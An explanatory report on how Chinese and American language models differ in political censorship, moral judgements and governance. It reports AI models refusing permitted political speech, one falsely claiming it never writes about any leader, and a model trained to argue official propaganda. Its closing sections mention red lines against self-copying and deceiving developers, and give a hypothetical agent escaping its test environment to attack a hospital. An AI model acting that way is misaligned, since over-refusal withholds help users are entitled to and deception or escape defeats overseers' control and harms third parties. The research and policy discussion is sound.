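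That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The largest of these differences is four questions, and much of the text in traditional characters comes from Taiwan, which might make answers in that script more favourable to Taiwan. The scoring is also debatable. Ko, who scored the answers, is a member of Taiwan's legislature. An answer failed if it contained phrases such as "One China principle", so a model could fail for accurately describing Beijing's position. A model also had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, although most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Still, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages, which is hard to explain by scoring alone.

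Models from other countries also have a national slant. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared how models rated political figures and found that the ratings varied with the developer's region and the language of the prompt. The effects of region and language are hard to separate because a developer's location influences which languages its model has to handle, what text the model learns from and which laws apply.

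### State media in the training text

Political slant can enter a model through its training data, before the developer makes any decision about politics. For their 2026 *Nature* study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than three million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, closely matched such articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

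A developer could not solve the problem by leaving official websites out of the training data. Waight and colleagues found that only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. A model therefore learns the Party's phrases from what looks like ordinary writing.

To test how state-scripted articles affect a model, researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 of these articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's nearly 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

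This experiment is good evidence that state media can cause a slant, because Waight and colleagues controlled the model's training text. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in commercial models, whose developers use far more text and do not publish the mixture. For commercial models, the researchers compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. In a blind comparison, human judges found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the judges' choices were no better than chance.

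Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in 37 other countries, each of which is home to most of the world's speakers of its main language. American models tended to describe governments that tightly control the media more favourably in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to publish more propaganda in the hope that models will learn from it.

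### Post-training and filters

Training text explains slant better than it explains refusals. Ordinary web pages rarely apologise for being unable to discuss a subject, so a model is unlikely to learn this habit from them. Models also refuse in English, even though English text on Tiananmen is plentiful, which suggests that refusals come from post-training. The classification test by Liu and colleagues suggests the same, because models correctly described requests that they would not carry out. This evidence does not show what instructions the developers gave their raters. Training text and post-training also probably reinforce each other.

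Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for political control inside the models. They used a method that compares the internal activity of two models and picks out patterns that only one of them has. They labelled one pattern in a small Qwen model "Chinese Communist Party alignment". Changing its strength changed how much the model censored and how closely its answers followed the Chinese government's position. They found a similar pattern in a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They also found an "American exceptionalism" pattern in Meta's Llama, which made the model assert American superiority when they strengthened it. They worked directly on the open-weight models, so a filter on a company's service could not have produced these results.

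Filters are easiest to identify when a service returns an error instead of an answer. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests that Quelle and colleagues sent to Kimi K3. If the model had written all 55 of those posts, it would have scored about 52 percent, still far below its 88 percent for uncontroversial facts. The visible filter therefore explains less than half of the drop, and the rest probably comes from the model itself. Some filters do more than block answers. Pan and Xu found that certain questions led Ernie Bot to suggest a change of topic and then erase the whole conversation.

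### What foreign users get

Older forms of Chinese censorship mostly stayed in China, because a regulator could give orders to a website but not to its foreign competitors. An open-weight model can take some of the restrictions abroad:

| Source of the behavior | Effect on users | Present in a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Missing events and official phrasing | Yes |
| Post-training | Refusals, evasions and official answers | Yes |
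| Filter on the company's service | Blocked answers and erased conversations | No |

The best test of how much political control remains in a copy of a Chinese model comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026 the Board tested two DeepSeek models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, mostly on computers in the United States. DeepSeek's filters could not have affected the answers, and the cloud companies' content filters were switched off. The models still refused about a third of requests to criticise authorities in China and four other countries that punish such criticism. Whenever they gave an opinion on whether there were good reasons to protest against Chinese authorities, they said there were none.

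Restrictions can also spread to models with other names. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ko cites 2025 research by Naseh and colleagues, which found that models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 had inherited its censorship. People using such a model may not know that it was trained on R1's answers.

How much this matters depends on how many people abroad use Chinese models. The clearest evidence is still these models' large shares of downloads on Hugging Face and of the text processed on OpenRouter. Both measures show that developers like the models, but they don't count users. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and someone else may download it many times without ever using it. Downloads also include those made in China. OpenRouter covers only requests sent through its own service, so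 it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

Many foreign users probably use Chinese models through other products. Google and Microsoft sell access to DeepSeek through their clouds, and 01.AI adapts Chinese models for businesses, including foreign ones. Pan and Xu mention that GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen, had raised concerns about censorship. Even developers in Taiwan have a practical reason to consider Chinese models, because a Qwen model did better than Western ones on a test about everyday life there.

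Most of these users will seldom notice political control. A programmer who uses Qwen to find an error in a payroll system has no reason to ask it about Tiananmen. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek and two OpenAI models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics, from gun policy to religion. Overall refusal rates were between 1.2 and 3.9 percent, although DeepSeek refused far more often on topics sensitive in China. The risk is greater for a school, newspaper or search engine that builds on a Chinese model, because its users do ask about history and politics. Pan and Xu point out that when a model refuses to discuss a banned event, people who already know about it lose little, while those trying to learn about it lose the most.

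### American models and other governments' laws

American models also refuse to criticise governments that punish criticism, although no American law requires it. The Oversight Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about the authorities in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising those in power, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) do not. On average the models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive group and 14 percent of those about the permissive one. The average conceals large differences:

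| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

On this test, DeepSeek's models fall within the American range. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every flyer the Board requested against Donald Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. It sometimes falsely said that it did not write such material about any political leader. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where criticising Xi is legal, yet Australians planning a protest against the Chinese government would have received less help from the model than people protesting against Trump.

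The Board could not determine the cause. Developers may have trained their models to avoid putting users at risk, and the models may have applied this caution to everyone. When models answered that there was no good reason to protest, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk if the government was restrictive, compared with 12 percent if it was permissive. But the Board warns that a model's explanation does not reliably show what caused its answer. Models may also have learned from news reports to associate certain leaders with illegal speech.

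DeepSeek's opinions of governments are harder to explain as caution. R1 gave favourable answers about China's leaders in the vast majority of cases but about Turkey's only 2 percent of the time, although Turkey was also in the restrictive group. Liu and colleagues likewise found a much larger China effect in Chinese models than in American ones. American developers are also free to remove the behaviour, and some of their models seem to lack it. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the Claude models the Board tested, wrote posts critical of China more readily than uncontroversial ones. Those were posts rather than protest flyers, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

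American companies can also make unannounced changes to what their models refuse. Dai and colleagues repeated their test every two weeks in the summer of 2025. In August, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more content about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing material on abortion pills, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send the pills by post. OpenAI had not announced either change, and the timing of the second does not prove a connection to the bill.

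## Do Chinese models make different moral judgements from American ones?

Chinese models answer ordinary moral questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable, much as American ones do. The largest comparison so far found that both groups' answers were closer to those of American survey respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. Chinese models differ more from American ones when a question involves China, political leaders or, in some tests, authority. Studies have reached opposite conclusions partly because they asked about different things.

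### Twenty models take two surveys

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese models and ten American ones two questionnaires that thousands of people had already answered. The Chinese models came from developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot, and the American ones came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5 by how well each describes them. The statements cover care for others, equality, proportionality (rewarding people for what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. The human answers came from 517 people in China and 515 in the United States.

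The other questionnaire consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, with answers on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). This time the comparison group was 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

Haslett and colleagues asked the questions in English and in Chinese. They told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or did not mention nationality. Each model answered 20 times under each combination of language and nationality, and the researchers averaged the answers.

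### How to compare a model with a person

The study measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two sets of ratings. A score of 1 means the same priorities, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite priorities. Suppose a model and two people rate three actions from 1 to 10. All three happen to give an average rating of 4, and the brackets show how far each rating is from that average:

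| | Divorce | Corporal punishment | Claiming benefits wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 (+4) | 2 (−2) | 2 (−2) |
| Person A | 7 (+3) | 1 (−3) | 4 (0) |
| Person B | 4 (0) | 6 (+2) | 2 (−2) |

Multiplying the model's bracketed number by person A's in each column and adding the results gives 12 + 6 + 0 = 18. Dividing this sum by the "length" of each row gives the similarity. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is √24 for the model and √18 for person A, so their similarity is 18 ÷ (√24 × √18), or about 0.87. For person B the sum is 0 − 4 + 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Using distances from the average prevents a person who is strict about everything from seeming to have different priorities.

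On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to American ones. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American models. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Haslett and colleagues found no evidence that a model's country of origin changed the gap.

The World Values Survey result is firmer than the one from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which does not distinguish Chinese and American respondents very well. Even the average Chinese answers to the questionnaire were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But all 20 models leaned towards the Americans much more strongly than that Chinese average did.

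A few subjects account for much of the gap. Chinese respondents considered homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and the models did, and they considered corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits more justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. On the other questionnaire, the gap came mainly from care for others, which Americans and the models rated highest of the six values and Chinese respondents rated about average.

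### Asking in Chinese

Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, moved its answers closer to those of Chinese respondents but didn't close the gap. On the World Values Survey questions, using a respondent's language and giving the model the respondent's nationality each raised its similarity to that respondent by about 0.04. In the same analysis, models built in the respondent's country were more similar by less than 0.01. The language of the question therefore had about five times as much effect as the country that made the model, though both effects were small.

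### Truth, loyalty and the community

Chinese and American models also make similar choices when two good things conflict. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and must choose between telling the truth and protecting him. Yuan and colleagues counted only clear preferences, in which a model made the same choice under four different wordings, and left out nine models that were too inconsistent. Two of the remaining 11 were Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and 01.AI's Yi-1.5-34B. On average, the 11 chose truth over loyalty in 93 percent of cases, the long term over the short term in 84 percent, the community over the individual in 72 percent and mercy over justice in 68 percent.

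*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Chinese and Western models rank these values in much the same way. Its charts on the dilemmas come from Yuan and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. It also describes the preference for the community as the most rigid of the four, although Yuan and colleagues found the models more hesitant about that choice than about truth and loyalty. More usefully, it found that stability varied within each country. When a dilemma became more serious step by step, Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4-Air kept fairly steady priorities, while Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models changed theirs.

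The preference for the community makes the American models look collectivist, but other researchers have found them individualist. The result therefore depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also wrote the dilemmas, and may have made one option sound more attractive than the other.

### Studies that found a difference

An earlier study, *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Haslett and colleagues. It tested two Chinese models, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie, and two American ones, ChatGPT and Gemini, on 472 scenarios in Chinese. The Chinese models leaned towards collectivist principles and the American ones towards individualist principles. But when 30 Chinese university students faced the same choices, their answers were closer to those of the American models.

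Differences in ability may explain part of the gap. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also asked the models whether certain kinds of conduct, such as shouting loudly, were moral, then checked whether each model's answer agreed with its choice in the matching scenario. ChatGPT was consistent 77 percent of the time, ChatGLM 52 percent and Ernie 42 percent. Each scenario had only two options, so the Chinese models were about as consistent as if they had chosen at random, which makes it hard to attribute firm moral beliefs to them.

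In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked four better models, two from each country, whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site. American models generally supported the right to decide how and when to die and a ban on unpaid internships, while Chinese models opposed both. The researchers conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they were made.

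That conclusion is based on a chart that includes only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which makes them look further apart. When Negru and colleagues used all the relevant statements, Qwen still matched the usual picture of Chinese culture, but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek accepted hierarchy about as little as the American models did, and it was the most favourable of the four to enjoying life. Unlike Haslett and colleagues, Negru and colleagues compared the models with published scores for each country rather than with people who had judged the same statements.

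The clearest differences are political. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, without telling them that the subject was ideology. Each model then judged, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. Compared with American models writing in English, Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, and less favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

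Buyl and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same country. Google's Gemini rated people associated with equality and environmental protection more favourably than xAI's Grok did, while Grok gave higher ratings to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's, perhaps because Alibaba wanted foreign customers and Baidu focused on Chinese ones.

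*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with four American models on dilemmas involving institutions and dilemmas between individuals. In Mandarin, DeepSeek rated conduct in the institutional dilemmas as less acceptable than the American models did (an average of 2.36 against 2.84) and conduct between individuals as more acceptable (2.12 against 1.79). In a second study, with other scenarios and other versions of the models, DeepSeek was again stricter about institutions, but most of its leniency about conduct between individuals did not reappear. According to the paper, moderation of Mandarin content is a likelier explanation than a general difference in moral outlook.

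### The same model in three studies

These findings can all be true, because one model can give American-looking answers on one subject and Chinese-looking answers on another. Three of the studies tested the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its survey answers were closer to those of American respondents, its responses to the debate statements fitted the usual picture of Chinese culture, and it belonged to the group of models that was more favourable to Communist leaders. Since the model was the same, much of the disagreement must come from differences between the tests.

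Chinese models differ most from American ones on the subjects that Chinese regulators care about most. The regulators' filing standard does not test opinions on divorce or mercy, for example. A Chinese developer has a strong reason to adjust what its model writes about Hong Kong activists, but much less reason to make it disapprove of casual sex, even though many Chinese respondents disapprove of it.

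### Training text and post-training

If developers leave a model's ordinary moral judgements mostly alone, those judgements will depend heavily on its training text. About half the text on the web is in English, so a developer that needs as much text as possible will use a lot of English. Haslett and colleagues consider this a probable reason for the American lean. They also mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which could have passed on those models' values.

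Post-training may also push models in the same direction, because developers in both countries reward them for being harmless, which is close to what the Moral Foundations Questionnaire calls care. That would explain why models rate care so highly, but not why they tolerate casual sex. Haslett and colleagues could not test any of these explanations because the developers do not publish their training data.

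There is some evidence that training on more Chinese text affects a model's moral judgements. Liu, Gu and colleagues report that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra training in Chinese gave answers strongly resembling those of Chinese survey respondents, while the answers from Meta's own version leaned towards those of Americans. The extra training may have included more than ordinary Chinese text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

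National loyalties, by contrast, seem to come mainly from post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after post-training. It asked them which country had acted more justifiably in disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft. A small version of Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China before post-training, but afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1 when asked in English.

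No other Chinese model in the study ended up clearly favouring China. Two finished close to neutral, and 01.AI's Yi moved slightly against China. The three Western models all became less favourable to China, so post-training also changed national preferences in models made outside China. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether any developer intended these changes. All seven models were small, and the test left out subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang.

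Their data also show signs of influence from the training text. Even before post-training, all seven models were somewhat more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, which would be expected if Chinese-language text contains a lot of state media. These shifts were mostly small, and post-training changed Qwen far more.

### Training a model towards official values

Developers can also change a model's values on purpose. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Alignment*, a study from Minzu University of China in Beijing, trained a model called VC-LLM to follow China's "mainstream values" on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that had already received extra training in Chinese, and continued in three stages:

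1. The model read 33.7 gigabytes of text on the five subjects, including official news, government websites, policies and books.
2. It practised answering questions and rebutting statements that conflicted with the desired values. Much of this material came from official sources, such as the remarks of foreign ministry spokespeople.
3. It trained on 64,238 further examples that other models had produced. One model wrote provocative questions, another answered them from the Chinese government's point of view, and a third threw out answers that were evasive, incomplete or off-message.

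Gao and colleagues then tested VC-LLM and other models on 174 questions in each language. Another small Qwen model graded the answers. An answer fully in line with China's mainstream values earned 5 points, a neutral one 3, and one that contradicted those values or was false earned 1. Failing to answer earned nothing. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|
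| VC-LLM | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| VC-LLM without the third stage | 3.72 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.40 | 3.60 |
| Llama 3 with extra Chinese training | 2.75 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.10 |

The third stage made the largest difference, especially in English. It also worked on a small Qwen model, raising its score from 3.31 to 4.87 in English and from 4.21 to 4.86 in Chinese. A government could therefore use this method to make Chinese models defend its positions abroad much more strongly than they do as released. It would not need a model of its own, since VC-LLM is derived from an American one, and the method is not specific to China.

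Users would also find the result harder to notice than today's refusals. GPT-4o told a user that conduct in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, while VC-LLM said that Xinjiang had no human rights problem and argued this in detail. VC-LLM's training rewarded such arguments and filtered out evasive answers.

The scores don't show that VC-LLM shares the values of the Chinese public. "Mainstream" here means official, because the training material came largely from the state and nobody asked ordinary people about their values. The grading also gives one point both to a falsehood and to a true statement that contradicts the government. The grader was a Qwen model that Gao and colleagues had instructed to adhere to Chinese values, although its scores exactly matched human graders' about 87 percent of the time.

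VC-LLM also took China's side on the 1969 border clash with the Soviet Union at Zhenbao Island, but got the time and place wrong. All the questions concerned sensitive subjects, so the experiment does not show whether the same method would change a model's judgements about divorce, honesty or care. It probably could if someone supplied the examples, but Chinese regulators have so far shown little interest in asking for that.

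### Answers to a survey and advice to a user

A model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from its behaviour. It is also strange to ask software how well a statement about raising children describes it. Buyl and colleagues avoided such questions because small changes in wording can change models' answers.

Asking models for advice is closer to ordinary use. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three American models for advice on ten dilemmas, including arranged marriages and conflicts between a career and parents' wishes, for users described as coming from ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the values people in those countries had reported in the World Values Survey. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. But when an employee wanted to challenge a manager, the models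 recommended more deference than would be expected from the survey.

That test included no Chinese models, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek or Qwen would give a user in Lagos the same advice. Even good evidence about the advice models give would not show what AI agents do when they act for someone, such as choosing which job applicants to reject.

Five of the 20 models in the study by Haslett and colleagues, three American and two Chinese, refused at least one World Values Survey question every time, so the main result on that survey comes from the other 15. When the models were given a nationality, only three had to be left out, and the same subjects still explained the American lean. A bigger problem is that the newest models in the study, such as Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, and their developers have since released several more generations.

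### American values and shared values

Chinese models' resemblance to Americans does not show that they hold shared human values. Americans are one national group, and on sex and divorce they are more permissive than people in many countries. The resemblance is also only relative. Across all versions of the test, the average similarity between a model and an individual respondent was 0.43 on the World Values Survey questions and 0.21 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), which used a different survey of cultural values, found that Chinese models differed from Chinese respondents on every dimension and American models from American respondents.

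Matching Chinese respondents more closely would not necessarily bring a model closer to shared human values. For example, a model could match them more closely by approving more of corporal punishment. People within each country also disagree widely, so a user in China who accepts divorce may be better served by an answer that resembles American views than by the average Chinese one.

Most of these studies look for differences, so they favour questions that divide people. Questions on which Chinese and American respondents agree don't help researchers tell which group a model resembles more. To measure alignment with shared values, researchers would need to start with judgements that large majorities accept in most countries, and test whether models follow them in their advice and actions as well as in their survey answers.

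## Can countries with different values agree on alignment standards?

Countries with different values already agree on many ways to define and test AI systems, and they are beginning to agree on a few things nobody should let AI do. They have made very little progress on which values a model should hold. This is to be expected, because the three subjects require different amounts of common ground. Engineers from China and Germany can settle how to measure a model's error rate without discussing free speech. Governments can agree to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions even if they share little besides a fear of the consequences. But they would have to agree on free speech to write a standard for how chatbots should answer questions about protests.

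### Who writes technical standards

Most general-purpose AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards organisations, one per country. The American member of ISO is a private non-profit, while China's is part of a government agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR).

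A national member proposes a standard, and the project goes ahead if enough other members vote for it and promise to send experts. The experts write drafts and the members comment on them. In the main vote, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Neither China nor the United States can therefore pass or block a standard alone.

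The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for managing its AI, assess risks, keep records and review the results. An outside auditor can certify that it does. The organisation decides which risks are acceptable, so a Chinese and an American company could both earn the certificate even if their chatbots gave opposite accounts of the Tiananmen massacre.

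The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes AI standards. Its members are governments, although companies take part in the work. This arrangement suits China, whose officials and companies are used to working together on standards.

ISO, IEC and ITU standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. But World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and countries with few experts of their own often copy international standards. So a voluntary standard can become law in countries that had little part in writing it.

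### The standards China leads

China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), which reported on a SAMR press conference on 24 November. Of these, 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance, security and human-computer interaction. The other 49 are for particular industries and uses, including smart cities and manufacturing.

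The agency that led these standards also produced the count, which does not separate published standards from drafts. "Leading" a standard usually means proposing it and supplying the editor, which gives a country influence over the first draft but no extra votes. The large share of industrial standards suggests that much of the motive is commercial, since a factory standard that matches how Chinese machines already work makes those machines easier to sell.

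The Chinese-led project closest to alignment is a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which China developed with several other countries. SAMR describes it as the first international standards proposal on governing this technology. It gives as examples deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which someone plants corrupted material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves. Neither risk concerns only the Communist Party; a bank in Toronto, for example, has as much reason as one in Shanghai to fear a fake video of its chief executive.

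SAMR's description shows no sign of political content, though SAMR has an obvious interest in making the guideline sound neutral. Any political content would probably enter such a text through a definition. China's domestic filing standard treats harm to the national image as a safety risk, and other countries would probably vote down a clause like that. They might accept a vaguer one that required developers to prevent "illegal content". A German developer would then apply it to Holocaust denial, and a Chinese developer would apply it to discussion of Tiananmen. The clause would allow a censored model to comply with an international safety standard, though it would not impose Chinese censorship on Germany.

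A standard can also have political effects even when its wording is purely technical. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. A common format for storing face data does not specify whom the police may search for, but it lets governments buy systems that can search for anyone more cheaply. A country that adopts the format may have no law limiting how such systems are used.

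### Why Europe writes its own

The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards written to fit the EU's AI Act. The EU could have relied on the international standards, and its standards bodies have long-standing agreements for adopting ISO and IEC texts. A company that follows the "harmonised" standards written for the Act can presume that it complies with the parts of the law they cover.

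The main reason is that ISO and IEC usually define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects older women. If none of them finds out or sues, the employer may reasonably record a small risk to itself, even though the women have lost their chance of a job. A standard for the AI Act has to make the developer consider the harm to the women, even if the risk to the employer is negligible.

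Technical agreement stops being enough when a standard has to settle how much harm to a person is too much. That is a judgement about values, and Europe did not want to leave it to a worldwide committee or to each company. This choice led to the delay that helped to postpone the Act's high-risk rules. China did not cause this split, because Europe would have needed its own texts even if the committee had consisted entirely of Americans and Canadians.

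### From Bletchley to the scientists' red lines

At a summit hosted by Britain in November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The dangers it named included misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories promised to study the risks together but took on no specific duties, and they accepted that their national policies might differ.

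This unity did not last. Fifteen months after Bletchley, at the third summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement. The United States refused, as did Britain, which had hosted the first summit.

Scientists have been more specific than governments. Since 2023, leading researchers from China and the West have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its developers about its abilities. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) reports that participants at the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that outsiders can verify, proof of safety from developers, and more research on systems that are safe by design. They also warned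 that some current systems already showed "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control.

The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed the Shanghai statement, as did Andrew Yao and Fu Ying of China's AI safety association. Scientists can agree more easily than diplomats partly because their signatures don't commit anyone to anything. But scientists do reach people in power. On the same trip, Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who belongs to the Party's 24-member leadership body, the Politburo.

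Their red lines concern what a system does, so agreeing on them requires few shared values. A liberal and a Party official can both object to a model that copies itself onto other computers, for quite different reasons.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Asia Society says this was because diplomats and generalists ran the talks and neither side brought people with both technical knowledge and authority over advanced models.

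The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026. After the summit in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would start a new government dialogue. They held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI", because Trump dislikes the usual name.

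The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed much more:

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Agreed, next round in November | Agreed, next round by November |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| AI under human control (November) | Xi called for coordination to ensure it | Mentioned for military decisions |
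| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Not mentioned | Trump said that both leaders favoured them |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Not mentioned | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders agreed |

The September agreements are well established because both governments announced them, but only one side has reported the November ones. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has only one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or a military agreement.

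The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's television interview with NBC. He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). On the same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for cooperation. Trump's two positions are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or apply only to governments, but hard to reconcile if they are supposed to bind American companies.

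AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the military understanding in a CNBC interview the next day. He first said humans would be involved in "any military decisions", but ended by saying that "no major military operation" would start without one. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second would let a commander approve an offensive and leave every later choice to software. The word "involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets.

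China's silence is not a denial, since official readouts are selective and Xi had already publicly accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. A written text would settle what each side thinks it has promised. Trump and Xi could produce one in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Around the same time, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and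 objected to ideological dividing lines and closed circles, Sina reported.

### What an incident channel needs

The channel for AI incidents has drawn comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone", a typed-message link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Bessent said in November that it was meant to let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. As Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two governments have not made clear which incidents would justify a call or what the caller would have to disclose.

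Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese investigators trace the attack to the United States and may conclude that the American government ordered it. A call from Washington within the hour could prevent retaliation. But first the company has to notice the escape and report it to the government, although no general federal law requires such reports. Someone in Washington then has to decide that the attack is serious enough to call Beijing about. The caller must know enough about the agent to help the Chinese stop it, and somebody in Beijing has to answer and believe the explanation.

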